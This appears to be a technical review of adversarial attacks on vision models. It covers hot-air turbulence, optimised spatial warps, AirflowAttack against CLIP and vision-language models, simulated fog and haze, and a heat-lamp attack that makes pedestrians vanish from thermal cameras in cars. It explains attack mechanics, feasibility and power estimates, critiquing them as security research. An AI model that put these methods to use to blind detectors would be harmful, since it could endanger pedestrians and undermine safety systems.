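The benefit carried over almost fully to the second simulator and much less to the third. The other two detectors also improved in every test. Uzun and Akagündüz call their P2S settings harsh. They set the Fried parameter to 1.45 cm at a wavelength of 10.5 micrometres over 4 km. By Chan and Chimitt's formula, that requires a Cn² of about 5 × 10⁻¹², some 50 times the strong end of the natural range. The lowest scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of how detectors perform on an ordinary hot day.

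A detector can also work on restored frames. In *DMAT*, Hill, Achim and colleagues (2025) applied P2S to everyday photographs, and the mean average precision of one detector, YOLO11x, fell from 0.576 to 0.101. Training a restoration network and a detector together raised the score to 0.419. The network compares each frame with neighbouring ones, including four later frames, so at 30 frames per second its output would lag by at least 0.13 seconds. The test was easier than real video in one respect, because each clip was a single still photograph with 50 frames of turbulence laid over it, and all the movement came from the simulated air.

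### Tests on real footage

All the results so far come from simulated turbulence, mainly because researchers need to know where the objects are to score a detector, and need the same scene without haze to measure the harm. *MAMAT* (2025) describes a restoration network trained partly on 12 real turbulent sequences, but tests detection only on simulated turbulence, because the underlying photographs come with labelled objects. *JDATT* (2025), another study of detection through turbulence, also simulates it with P2S.

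A 2026 competition used videos that its entrants describe as real-world turbulence. The task was to outline moving objects, which is related to detection but distinct from it. The second-place entry, described in *A Trajectory-Driven Spatio-Temporal Refinement Solution for CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), raised the average overlap between predicted and true outlines to 0.725, from 0.639 for the existing software it built on. Without a clear-air version of the same footage, neither figure shows how much of the remaining error comes from the turbulence.

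Haze can add objects as well as hide them. Li and colleagues had to remove false objects along the borders of the picture and small fragments that appeared for a few frames. Their software follows points through the whole video instead of comparing only neighbouring frames, so the random jitter largely averages out and a car's real movement remains.

Filming labelled pictures on a monitor through turbulent air could test a detector in real turbulence, with the contents of each picture already known. *High-Quality and Efficient Turbulence Mitigation with Events* (2026) filmed clean pictures on a monitor this way, from 3 m away through turbulence from several gas sources. It also filmed traffic, cranes and buildings at distances of 1 to 8 km, and used these recordings to train and test image restoration. *Continuous Exposure-Time Modeling for Realistic Atmospheric Turbulence Synthesis* (2026)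 used a collection of existing footage to test restoration models trained on simulated turbulence.

### Warps optimised to mislead a classifier

None of these studies chose a distortion for its effect on the model. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, did, and their method is the closest digital counterpart to an attack with bent light. Instead of making pixels lighter or darker, it moves them. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly different place in the original:

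x_adv(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

Here x is the original image, u and v are the coordinates of a pixel, and Δu and Δv are its displacements. If the new position falls between pixels, the method blends the four nearest ones. The displacements of all the pixels together form a field f, and a computer searches for the field that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ L_flow(f)

The first term stays positive until the classifier scores the attacker's chosen wrong answer highest. The second, a smoothness term, adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it penalises jagged warps. Moving the whole picture sideways adds no penalty, because all the neighbours move together. The constant τ, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the weight of the smoothness term.

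The search nearly always succeeded when it had full access to the model. Success rates were at least 99.95% on handwritten digits, and 99.6% and 98.8% for two classifiers of small colour photographs. In larger photographs, the method made a classifier label a mountain bike as a goldfish, a dog or a cat. Nearly 90% of the displacement in that example fell on the bicycle. In the smaller images, the largest shifts tended to be near the edges of objects.

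The shifts in photographs were tiny. Xiao and colleagues report a typical displacement of 0.000211 for images 299 pixels wide, without giving a unit. The unit can hardly be pixels, because rounding the brightness values would erase so small a movement. If the figure is a fraction of the image's width, the displacement is about 0.06 pixels. On the same assumption, it was about 0.09 pixels in colour photographs 32 pixels wide and 1.5 pixels in images of digits 28 pixels wide. *ADef* (2018) describes a similar method, which also treats the deformation as a field of displacements and builds it up in repeated steps.

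People notice these warps more often than the first study, by Xiao and colleagues, suggested. That study showed participants an original and a warped photograph side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, set no time limit and asked whether the two pictures were the same. Participants said yes to 87% of identical pairs but only 51% of pairs with a warped copy.

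Aydin and colleagues then warped only the colour information, not the brightness. Displacements of less than one pixel in each direction still misled classifiers on 88.8% of the images in one set and 86.8% in another. Hot air cannot do the same, because it bends all visible colours by nearly the same amount, and a thermal image has no colour to shift.

Evidence conflicts on whether warps are harder to defend against than changes to pixel values. Xiao and colleagues found that 28% to 50% of warps succeeded against networks trained to resist pixel changes, compared with at most 23% for two pixel-based attacks. In Aydin and colleagues' tests on a different network, the same kind of warp succeeded 27% to 74% of the time, while one of those pixel-based attacks succeeded 66% to 91% of the time. Slight blurring restored accuracy on warped colour photographs to only 45% to 50%, and an attacker who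 took the blur into account succeeded nearly every time.

### Can hot air take the right shape?

A 100 °C plume close to a lens with a 60° view can shift the image by 0.38 pixels, several times the average displacement that Xiao and colleagues needed to fool classifiers of photographs. The shift is large enough, but it would also have to point in particular directions, as theirs did. Random shifts averaging 1.8 pixels hardly affected VfNet, while optimised shifts of less than a tenth of a pixel defeated classifiers almost every time. The difference is large, but the comparison is rough because detecting cars and classifying photographs are different tasks.

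An optimised field for a 299 × 299 pixel image consists of 178,802 numbers, two for each pixel. Air offers much coarser control. At 1 m from a camera with a 60° view, the visible area is about 1.15 m wide and 0.65 m high. If the air varies in 1 cm patches, about 7,500 patches fill the view, and air from each drifts into the next. A much simpler warp might be enough to mislead a particular model, but the air would still have to produce the right one. *Object recognition in atmospheric turbulence scenes* (2022) notes that the small displacements in real turbulence appear at random in all directions.

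Air cannot warp an image in every possible way. Each ray bends according to the sideways gradient of the refractive index, so the displacements behind a thin plume are the slopes of a single surface. Such a field can stretch or squeeze part of a picture but cannot rotate it. Xiao and colleagues' search does not have this restriction, so a plume could not produce some of the fields it finds, even if someone controlled the air perfectly.

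Even vigorous haze changes little during a daylight exposure, so the pattern is easy to hold for one exposure, but a few frames later a new random pattern has replaced it.

The warp also has to line up with the target so that its strongest shifts fall on the object's edges. This is easier when both the camera and the object are stationary. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 33 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, so it would pass a plume 1 m ahead after three frames. A plume further down the road would stay in view longer but shift the image less.

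An attacker has some coarse control through the position, size and temperature of the heat source, which determine the plume's average shape. The attacker could search for the arrangement that causes the most errors, much as *AdvRain* searched for the worst positions for raindrops. But unlike drops on a lens, hot air keeps moving, so an attacker could plan only the steady part of the distortion. In Ma and colleagues' measurements over a hot plate, that part was about a quarter the size of the largest random swings.

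### What random shimmer can still do

An attacker who can't control the distortion pattern can still try to raise the error rate. The simulations suggest this would work best against small, distant objects seen through a telephoto lens, where detectors lose the most accuracy and hot air shifts the image furthest. A nearby pedestrian who fills much of a wide-angle image would be a poor target. Random distortion may also achieve much of what an optimised pattern does. In a purely digital comparison by Su and colleagues, simulated turbulence changed 33.6% of the answers from a set of models, while an optimised airflow-like pattern changed 48.5%.

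The attacker can also wait for a lucky frame. Suppose that each new pattern of haze has a 1% chance of hiding a pedestrian. If the pattern renews itself every 83 milliseconds, roughly as in Huang and colleagues' set-up, the camera sees about 12 patterns a second, and the chance of at least one miss in ten seconds is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

A single miss matters little to a system that tracks objects over time. Hiding the pedestrian for a whole second would take about 12 misses in a row. Even if each pattern had a 50% chance of hiding the pedestrian, that would happen only about once in 4,000 attempts if misses were independent. Real misses are not independent, because a person who is barely detectable in one frame is likely to be barely detectable in the next. Long gaps would therefore be more common than this, but the attacker could not choose when they happened.

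The risk is greater for a system that relies on a single picture, because no later frame can correct a bad one. Even then, the attacker would not know in advance whether the haze would hide the object, blur it or leave it recognisable.

Several teams, including Huang and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and the researchers who used the monitor and gas sources, have put turbulent air in front of a visible-light camera. They did so to measure the distortion or develop software that removes it, not to find out how often the air would make a detector fail.

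## What did the first airflow-shaped attack on infrared models show?

In July 2026, Su and colleagues published AirflowAttack, which adds a faint pattern resembling drifting warm air to infrared pictures of the ground taken from above. The pattern often changed the answers of models that classify or describe such pictures, but the results don't show that the airflow shape made the attack stronger. The pattern existed only in software, and the infrared pictures were almost certainly generated by software from colour photographs.

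### How the attack makes its pattern

The hypothetical attacker can change pictures between the sensor and the model. The attacker computes one pattern using a surrogate model, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on infrared-style pictures, and adds it to every picture, so it has to work whatever the picture contains. Computing the pattern took four to six minutes on one graphics card.

The change δ to each pixel comes from this formula:

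δ = ε · tanh(aP + rR) · G

P is a fixed airflow field, a simulated picture of warm and cool air mixing. R is the learned residual, which starts as a coarse grid of 32 × 32 numbers that the software enlarges to the size of the picture and blurs. The number a, also learned, sets the strength of the airflow field and stays between 0.85 and 1.15, while r is fixed at 0.6. G is a gate between 0 and 1, calculated from P, that lets the pattern through where the airflow is strong and suppresses it elsewhere.

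The limit ε is 100 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than 100 levels. The gate makes most pixels change far less. In the main run, the average change was 3.4 levels and the largest was 87.6.

The search minimises the sum of two terms:

8 · L_conf + L_air

L_conf, which makes the pattern disruptive, is the surrogate's confidence in its original answer after the attack divided by its confidence before. L_air, which keeps the pattern looking like airflow, is 1 minus the correlation between the pattern and the airflow field, so it is zero when the two have exactly the same shape.

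The paper's two descriptions of its method differ. The airflow term has a weight of 2 in the main text and 1 in the appendix, and the learning rates differ too. Minimising the first term as printed in the main text would make the surrogate more confident in the correct caption, which is the opposite of the aim. The appendix and the section on computation both give 325 learned values, but a 32 × 32 grid plus the number a makes 1,025. (An 18 × 18 grid would give 325.) These inconsistencies don't disprove the results, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which version produced them.

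### What happened to the models' answers

Su and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP on 9,720 pictures. For each picture, each version chose the best match from a list of scene types. They also tested six vision-language models that answer questions in words, including Qwen2.5-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba.

For comparison, they also tried four unoptimised patterns under the same limit of 100 levels. One imitates turbulence by warping and slightly blurring the picture. Another adds stripes like a faulty sensor's. A third adds seven smooth warm or cold blobs, modelled on hot and cold blocks that other researchers had hidden in clothing. The last imitates a sensor whose readings have drifted unevenly.

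| Pattern | Attack success on CLIP (mean of five) | Correct scene answers (mean of six models) | Average change per pixel, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4% | 0 |
| AirflowAttack | 48.5% | 18.1% | 4 |
| Simulated turbulence | 33.6% | 18.0% | 11 |
| Sensor stripes | 37.0% | 19.4% | 19 |
| Hot and cold blocks | 29.2% | 20.2% | 22 |
| Sensor drift | 27.7% | 19.8% | 19 |

AirflowAttack disrupted CLIP more than the other patterns did. Its success rate was highest on the surrogate, at 54.2%, and averaged 47.1% on the other four versions. Its lead was smallest on the largest version, where it succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for simulated turbulence.

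The paper doesn't report how often CLIP chose correctly before the attack, and in the published examples its original confidence was often low. Any change in CLIP's first choice counts as a success, even the change from "grey river" to "river" in one example. Other changes were more serious, such as when CLIP labelled a beach "tall buildings" with 56% confidence. The attack was least effective on scenes with strong geometry. In a smaller labelled set, the pattern changed the surrogate model's answer for all nine desert pictures but only two of 19 pictures of dense housing.

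In another test, each CLIP model chose the closest of 1,000 captions for a picture. The pattern changed the top caption 94.4% to 98.8% of the time. This is weak evidence of the pattern's strength, because ordinary blur can have a similar effect. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) blurred colour aerial pictures and found that the top text changed for 83% to 97% of them, using the same five types of CLIP model. When many captions fit a picture about equally well, almost any disturbance reorders them.

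AirflowAttack's advantage disappeared in the models that answer in words. It cut Qwen2.5-VL's scene accuracy from 35.24% to 21.83%, but the hot and cold blocks caused exactly the same fall, and the stripes and simulated turbulence caused slightly larger ones. Averaged over all six models, simulated turbulence was as harmful as AirflowAttack's optimised pattern, possibly because three of them (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and GeoChat) process images with the same large type of CLIP on which that pattern had barely beaten turbulence.

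All six models were also poor at the task to begin with, and the newest dates from early 2025. Current models may respond differently.

The airflow pattern's one real advantage is that it changes the pictures much less than the others do. Su and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score how much worse Qwen2.5-VL's answers became. The airflow pattern scored 18.0, behind turbulence at 30.1, the blocks at 23.2 and the stripes at 21.4. It came first only after they divided each score by the average change to the picture. This assumes that a pattern half as strong does half the damage, which nobody checked. It would have been fairer to weaken every pattern to the same average change and then compare the damage.

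The paper gives the sample size as 1,000 pictures, but every scene accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 820. The falls for Qwen2.5-VL, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.6 are far too big to be chance with either number. LLaVA-1.5's fall from 21.46% to 16.22% passes the paper's strictest statistical test with 1,000 pictures, but would fail it with 820.

### Did the pattern create false thermal evidence?

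Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-VL's reported score for naming infrared cues rose under attack, from 86.59% to 94.43%. Su and colleagues conclude that the model misidentified the added pattern as real thermal evidence, such as temperature gradients or convection, and described it confidently.

The score is weak evidence for this. The question listed features for the model to mention if they were present: greyscale intensity, high contrast, bright structures, dark or smooth regions, and outlines. An answer scored well if it contained the expected cues, and almost any disturbance can add contrast or dark regions to a picture. A model could also raise its score by repeating more of the list in the question.

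The comparison patterns also raised Qwen2.5-VL's score, to between 93.90% and 94.07%, even though two of them imitate sensor faults rather than moving air. InstructBLIP's score rose under all five patterns, but least under the airflow pattern. The other four models scored lower under every pattern.

In some published examples, models describe thermal features that the original picture lacked. Without a count of how often this happened, or a comparison with undisturbed pictures, it's unclear whether the pattern made models do this more often.

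### Does the airflow shape matter?

Su and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on 416 pictures to see what each part contributed. The full method succeeded 47.9% of the time and the version without the airflow term 48.0%, which is no real difference in a sample of this size. Success fell to 39.5% without the term that lowers the surrogate's confidence, and the fixed airflow field alone succeeded 38.5% of the time.

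Optimisation therefore added about nine percentage points. The unoptimised airflow field was about as disruptive as the sensor stripes, which scored 39.5% on the same model with a larger set of pictures.

However, the pattern still resembles the airflow without the airflow term, because the fixed field P remains in the formula. Its correlation with P was 0.844 without the term and 0.893 with it. The test therefore shows only that a slightly closer resemblance doesn't weaken the attack. The paper doesn't test whether the shape itself helps, which would require replacing P with a different smooth pattern or random noise and optimising the result just as hard.

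The correlation of 0.893 is also limited as a measure of realism, because the airflow field is itself simulated and Su and colleagues did not compare it with a recording of real air. They take the correlation as a hint that a physical version might be feasible, but acknowledge that this has not been demonstrated.

Stronger patterns succeeded more often. On these 416 pictures, the mean success rate on the five CLIP models was 12.9% with a limit of 20 levels, 42.2% with a limit of 100, and 59.7% with a limit of 200. A pattern covering the whole picture succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 34.6% for one confined to the top.

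### Simulated haze, fog and cloud

Earlier work on haze gives a clearer picture of why optimisation matters. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, added haze to everyday photographs with a standard formula:

H = I·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here I is the clear picture, H is the hazy one, A is the brightness of the haze, β is its density and d is the distance to each part of the scene. The further away something is, the less of its own light gets through.

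When the computer could choose only one brightness and one density of haze for the whole picture, the attack fooled four classifiers on 3% to 9% of photographs. When brightness and density could vary smoothly across the picture, it succeeded on 96% to nearly 100%. Both versions look like haze, but the second was so effective because the computer could decide where to make the haze thicker. Someone with a real fog machine would lack that control.

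FogFool, the attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to colour pictures taken from above. It blends 60% simulated fog with 40% of the original picture. Most classifiers kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy in plain fog of this density. Fog optimised with full access to the model fooled classifiers on 96.8% of pictures in one collection and almost all of those in another. On five models that the attacker could not access, it fooled an average of 51.6% and 83.7% of the time on the two collections.

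The search takes 20 small steps, and after blending these can change a pixel by only about 10 levels out of 255, apart from the effects of smoothing. The attack therefore relies on faint, carefully placed variations within the fog. Unlike AirflowAttack, which uses one pattern for all pictures, FogFool computes new fog for each one. Its success rates exclude pictures that the model had already misclassified, so they are not directly comparable with AirflowAttack's.

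Zhuang and colleagues also tested two simple defences. After JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, FogFool fooled one classifier on 30.1% of pictures, barely more than the 28.1% for a conventional attack that alters individual pixels. The gap was much larger after smoothing, when FogFool still fooled another classifier on 68.3% of pictures, while two conventional attacks fell to about 23%. Smooth patterns survive smoothing better than fine noise, so AirflowAttack might too, but Su and colleagues tested no defences. Some of FogFool's resilience may also come from the fog, which removes 60% of the picture's contrast before smoothing.

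CloudWeb, the attack in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, targets a system that retrieves text related to a picture before answering a question about it. The attack adjusts five settings of a simulated cloud, such as opacity and edge softness, so that the system retrieves text about weather. With one CLIP model, the optimised cloud raised the share of pictures with weather text among the top five results from 0.71% to 43.29%, compared with 16.43% for an unoptimised cloud. With another model, the share with the optimised cloud was only 8.57%.

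On three of the other four CLIP models, clouds optimised for the first model worked better than clouds optimised for the model under attack, so the search for the best cloud was probably not very thorough. The attack was also not very discreet, since 21 of the 30 people to whom Han and colleagues showed one attacked picture judged the cloud to be artificial.

All of these attacks are digital tests. None of the researchers made haze, fog or cloud in front of a camera.

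### Where the infrared pictures came from

Su and colleagues took their pictures from five public collections of aerial and satellite images and write that they kept only files whose names or metadata marked them as infrared. But at least two of the collections, RSICD and NWPU-Captions, consist of ordinary colour images, according to *Bootstrapping Interactive Image-Text Alignment for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2023). RSICD's came from map services such as Google Earth and Baidu Map. Filtering these two collections could not have produced thermal pictures.

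The likely explanation is in another July 2026 paper, *MonoIR-RS* by Han, Ma and colleagues, which shares five authors with AirflowAttack. It describes a collection of 600,000 infrared-style pictures based on the same five sources. The researchers state that all five sources contain only visible-light images, and that they made the infrared versions with DiffV2IR, a model that translates colour pictures into infrared style.

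*AirflowAttack* and *MonoIR-RS* very probably use the same pictures, because so many of their numbers match. Both have 10,000 test pictures, with the same number from each of five sources (8,138, 1,096, 515, 164 and 87). Both have 48,616 captioned pictures for training and 416 for validation. Both also reduce the test set to 9,720 pictures, though they explain this differently. *AirflowAttack* describes these as the pictures with a scene label, while *MonoIR-RS* describes them as those left after removing 280 files whose names suggested colour images.

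The synthetic infrared pictures in *MonoIR-RS*, which were converted from colour photographs, resembled real infrared more closely than simple greyscale versions did. Compared with 804 real infrared pictures taken from the air, they had a distance score of 85.2, against 126.3 for greyscale, where lower is closer. But a colour photograph doesn't record temperature, so no conversion can recover it. For example, a converted picture can't show whether a parked car has just been driven or has stood there all night.

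Han, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same conversion in *FusionRS* and state this limit explicitly. They found that their pictures had about the same average brightness as real thermal pictures from drones but differed substantially in other respects. They call the collection infrared-style training data and "not physical thermal ground truth".

AirflowAttack's results therefore concern models trained and tested on artificial infrared. Even the best fine-tuned CLIP model in *MonoIR-RS* had an average retrieval score of only 19.2% on the 9,720 pictures, so these models were not especially reliable without an attack. We don't know whether the same pattern would mislead a model working with real thermal images. This would be easy to test digitally, because both papers by Han's group already used real aerial collections for checks.

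### Added brightness is different from bent light

AirflowAttack makes some pixels brighter and others darker, whereas real hot air mostly shifts parts of the image. In an image of a calm lake with an even temperature, the added pattern would be plainly visible, even though real hot air would not change the image.

The glow of clean hot air is also far too weak to produce the added pattern. If the picture spans 30 °C from black to white, one brightness level is about 0.12 °C, so the average change of 3.4 levels is about 0.4 °C and the peak change is about 10 °C. The 100 °C plume in the earlier worked example would make a wall behind it look only about 0.005 °C warmer, which is about 80 times smaller than even the average change.

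Of the patterns that Su and colleagues tested, the simulated turbulence is closest to what hot air does. It shifts parts of the image by up to about 5.5 pixels, varies the brightness slightly and adds blur. CLIP commonly takes images 224 pixels wide. If such an image covers a 45° view, a 5.5-pixel shift requires light to bend by about 20 milliradians, nearly 90 times as much as the edge of that plume bends it. In a 1° telephoto view, the same shift requires only 0.43 milliradians, about twice what the plume produces.

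The hot air would also have to be near the lens, so heating the air at ground level would have far less effect on a picture taken from an aircraft or satellite.

### What it would take to heat the ground

An attacker could try to reproduce the pattern by changing the temperature of the ground instead. At 30 °C from black to white, the full limit of 100 levels corresponds to about 12 °C. Suppose the attacker wants to keep an area 100 m by 100 m just 5 °C warmer than its surroundings, about half the peak of the actual pattern. In a light breeze, each square metre loses roughly 15 watts for every degree of extra warmth, about 6 of them as radiation and the rest to the air. The power needed is

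10,000 m² × 5 °C × 15 W/m²°C = 750 kW

That is as much power as 500 household heaters of 1,500 watts each, and it would only hold the temperature. First warming the top 5 cm of moist soil by 5 °C would take roughly another 1,400 kilowatt-hours, or nearly two hours at the same power.

The real pattern is weaker, with an average change of 0.4 °C, which lowers the estimate to about 60 kW for the same area. But pictures from above often cover far more ground. The images in NWPU-Captions are 256 pixels wide and each pixel covers between 0.2 and 30 m, so a single picture can show an area from 51 m to 7.7 km across. The same average change would need about 16 kW for the smallest area and 350 MW, the output of a medium-sized power station, for the largest.

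These figures treat every change as warming, but the pattern also has dark areas, which would need cooling. An attacker with only heaters could warm everything else instead, but that would take even more power.

Aligning the pattern with the picture is another problem. In the digital test, the pattern sits at the same place in every picture. A pattern on the ground would appear at a different position, size and angle each time because the aircraft or satellite moves. The attacker would have to know how the camera would frame the next picture, or find a pattern that worked from many positions. Su and colleagues did not test shifted, rotated or resized versions.

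The power needed depends mostly on the size of the heated area. Keeping a 2 m by 2 m panel 5 °C warmer takes only about 300 watts, which a small heater can supply. Heat is therefore much more practical against a thermal camera a few metres away than against one overhead.

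## What can a heat source in view do to a thermal camera?

A small hot object can make a pedestrian fade from a thermal image, leave a false human shape in the image after the object is gone, or create a reflection that a detector labels as a person. Bhupathiraju and colleagues produced all three failures outdoors with real cameras. Research on hot air still lacks this kind of evidence. It is much less certain how often a pedestrian would fade from the image in ordinary driving, partly because the manufacturer's documents contradict the study's account of one camera setting.

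### The lamp and the cameras

The heat source was an inexpensive ceramic terrarium lamp, 10 cm across in most of the tests. It reaches 240 °C and gives off strong infrared radiation but no visible light. It affects the camera through this radiation rather than by disturbing the air. The lamp dimmed a pedestrian by the same amount wherever the person stood, from 5 to 15 m away and up to 5 m to the side, whereas a plume of hot air distorts only the part of the picture behind the plume.

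The temperature half a metre from the lamp is only about 30 °C, so a passer-by would hardly notice the heat. A thermal camera can still record the lamp as very hot from many metres away. The lens focuses the lamp's radiation onto a few pixels, and as long as the lamp's image fills them, their brightness depends on the lamp's surface temperature, not its distance.

The team tested three cameras: the FLIR Boson, which is used in vehicles, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130. They ran the images through YOLOv8, its predecessor YOLOv5, and Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first picks out promising regions and then classifies them. The team had fine-tuned all three detectors on FLIR ADAS, a public collection of thermal images taken from cars.

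### How a hot object makes a pedestrian fade

A thermal sensor typically distinguishes 16,000 or more levels of radiation, but the image that reaches a detector usually has only 256 shades. Equalization maps the levels to shades. A non-linear method gives more shades to the temperatures that fill most of the scene. A linear method spaces them evenly between the coldest and hottest points, which works badly if one object is far hotter than everything else. FLIR (2021) writes in its Boson datasheet that the hot object then turns very bright and the rest of the scene very dark, leaving the shades in between unused.

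With the lamp in view, the T2S behaved almost exactly like a linear converter. Bhupathiraju and colleagues fitted its output with this formula:

I_out = α · 255 · (I_in − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here I_in is a pixel's raw value, I_out is its brightness in the finished image, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values anywhere in the picture. The constant α was 0.83 for this camera. (The paper's text swaps the labels for the values before and after equalization, but the formula only makes sense this way round.)

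If raw values rise evenly with temperature and a scene runs from 20 °C to 36 °C, a pedestrian at 32 °C has a brightness of 0.83 × 255 × 12/16, or 159, and a wall at 24 °C has a brightness of 53. When a lamp at 240 °C comes into view, the range grows from 16 °C to 220 °C, and the pedestrian's brightness falls to 12 and the wall's to 4. The pedestrian is as warm as before, but the contrast with the wall has shrunk from 106 shades to 8.

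The pedestrian in this example loses 93% of their brightness, close to the 91% that the team measured on the T2S with the lamp at full heat and 2 m away. With the lamp 20 m away, the team measured a 50% loss. The formula doesn't include distance, so the loss was probably smaller because the lamp appeared smaller in the image. At 20 m, it would span only about three pixels in the 640-pixel camera with a 60° view from the earlier examples, and lens blur would mix its radiation with that of its cooler surroundings.

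### Missed pedestrians outdoors

In the first outdoor test, the cameras were stationary while a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 m in front of them at night, with the lamp 5 m away. Without the lamp, the detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the lamp, all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from the Boson and the T2S. On the XK-C130, Faster R-CNN missed 54% of pedestrians at 5 m and 74% at 12 m.

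The team then moved the cameras towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, first on a small robotic vehicle starting 20 m away and then on a car starting 50 m away. Where the table gives a range, it spans the results for the different detectors.

| Speed | Boson: pedestrians missed | T2S: pedestrians missed | XK-C130: pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 93–100% | 97–100% | 56% |
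| 10 km/h | 90–100% | 94–100% | 48% |
| 40 km/h | 100% | 93–100% | 43–78% |

The conference slides by Bhupathiraju and colleagues give a figure of 73% for the T2S at 40 km/h, which is not in the paper. The XK-C130 uses an undisclosed equalization method, which may explain its better results.

The paper reports no miss rate for the same drives with the lamp off, although a video in the slides shows a detector finding the pedestrian without it. The missing figure matters most for the start of the car's approach, when some of the misses would probably have happened anyway. From 50 m, a person 1.7 m tall would be only about 19 pixels high in the 640-pixel example camera, while pedestrians in the detectors' training images averaged 118 pixels.

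The warm weather also made the attack easier. Average scene temperatures were 26 to 28 °C at night and 31 to 33 °C by day, so a person was only a few degrees warmer than the background. In colder weather, a pedestrian often stands out more, so the lamp would have to suppress a larger temperature difference.

Results from the XK-C130 suggest that the lamp is less effective in daylight. With Faster R-CNN, it succeeded 24% to 51% of the time by day, compared with 54% to 74% at night. Bhupathiraju and colleagues conclude that daylight made no difference, and on the Boson and T2S the detectors missed every pedestrian both by day and at night. But because the lamp hid everyone on those two cameras, a small effect of daylight wouldn't show up there, so the XK-C130 is a better test of whether daylight matters.

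### How often would a camera behave this way?

The team got the 100% result for the Boson after adjusting the camera's equalization to a setting they expected to make it linear, to imitate a scene with very varied temperatures. The result therefore doesn't show how a Boson with factory settings would perform. The paper mentions no such adjustment to the T2S, which performed almost as badly, so the failure doesn't depend entirely on that setting.

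This setting is the limit in plateau equalization, a common method in thermal cameras. The camera counts the pixels at each raw level, caps each count at the limit, and then divides the shades among the levels in proportion to the capped counts. The limit stops a large, even area such as the sky from taking most of the shades.

According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the conversion becomes linear when no count reaches the limit, because there is nothing to cut. They counted how many images in three public collections meet that condition:

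| Collection | Limit of 2,500 pixels | Limit of 3,500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR ADAS | 19% | 32% |
| ASL | 35% | 56% |
| LTIR | 61% | 70% |

The manufacturer, FLIR, describes the opposite relationship in its *LWIR Video Camera Application Note* (2014), written for several older models: a high limit leads to classic histogram equalization, and a low limit makes the conversion nearly linear. *Plateau equalization algorithm for real-time display of high-quality infrared imagery* (Vickers, 1996) also treats histogram equalization as a special case of the method.

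The arithmetic supports FLIR. If the limit never reduces a count, an area that fills 60% of the picture gets 60% of the shades. A lamp that fills 0.1% of the picture would get about 0.1% of them and would hardly dim anything else. The shares in the table are therefore poor estimates of how often a lamp would work.

This does not necessarily make the problem rarer. The older FLIR models have a default limit of 150 pixels, far below the 2,500 and 3,500 used in the study, and FLIR says a lower limit brings the conversion closer to linear. The Boson sets its limit as a percentage, 7% by default, and reserves 20% of its conversion for a linear part. The study's measurements remain valid whichever explanation is right, but someone would have to repeat them with factory settings to find out how common the failure is.

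The team's larger software test doesn't answer that question either. They added the lamp to stored images from FLIR ADAS and then converted every image linearly, so they assumed the fault and measured its consequences. With the lamp at 150 °C, the mean average precision for pedestrians fell below 0.1 for all three detectors. Faster R-CNN had started at 0.73, but YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were already weak on these images, starting at 0.35 and 0.30. Cars were harder to hide. Their scores fell below 0.10 for YOLOv5, 0.15 for Faster R-CNN and 0.25 for YOLOv8 only with the lamp at 240 °C.

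As the lamp grew hotter, YOLOv8's scores fell more steadily, while the other two models' scores dropped sharply. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect that YOLOv8 benefited from its original training, which included images with altered brightness and contrast.

Switching to another equalization method did not solve the problem. With CLAHE, which adjusts contrast separately in each region of the picture, the detectors still missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians and 31% to 46% of cars when the simulated lamp was near the target. With BBHE, which splits the raw values into a lower and an upper group at their average, they missed 72% to 87% of pedestrians and 51% to 65% of cars. The paper gives no miss rates without the lamp for these two tests, and two of the detectors had low starting scores, which suggests they would have missed many pedestrians anyway.

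### A false shape that outlasts the lamp

The second failure comes from calibration, in which the camera estimates how far each pixel has drifted and subtracts the error. Many cameras briefly close a shutter to do this, which, as FLIR's *What is a Non-Uniformity Correction (NUC)?* explains, is why a thermal picture sometimes freezes. Nothing in the scene can affect the estimate while the shutter is closed.

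Other cameras work without a shutter and estimate the errors from the scene. This relies on movement. As different things pass in front of a pixel, their temperatures average out, leaving the pixel's own error. If a hot object stays in one place, the camera treats part of its heat as sensor error. When the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting too much, which leaves a dark patch in the shape of the object until a later calibration removes it.

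On the T2S, the patch darkened gradually. Bhupathiraju and colleagues modelled this with a moving average:

I_t = ω · I_new + (1 − ω) · I_(t−1)

I_new is the newly corrected value of a pixel, I_(t−1) is its previous value in the finished image, and ω is the weight of the new value, about 0.2 for this camera. The patch reaches 67% of its full strength after five steps and 89% after ten, so a false obstacle can grow clearer after the lamp has gone.

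Camera engineers have known about the underlying problem for decades. Harris and Chiang (1998), in *Minimizing The "ghosting" Artifact In Scene-based Nonuniformity Correction*, describe objects that "burn in" and stay visible for thousands of images after leaving the view. SPIE's *Improved nonuniformity correction using bilateral filters* names strong edges and hot points as the main causes of ghosting in one widely used method. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added to this knowledge by deliberately using the effect to create a particular false object and measuring how detectors respond.

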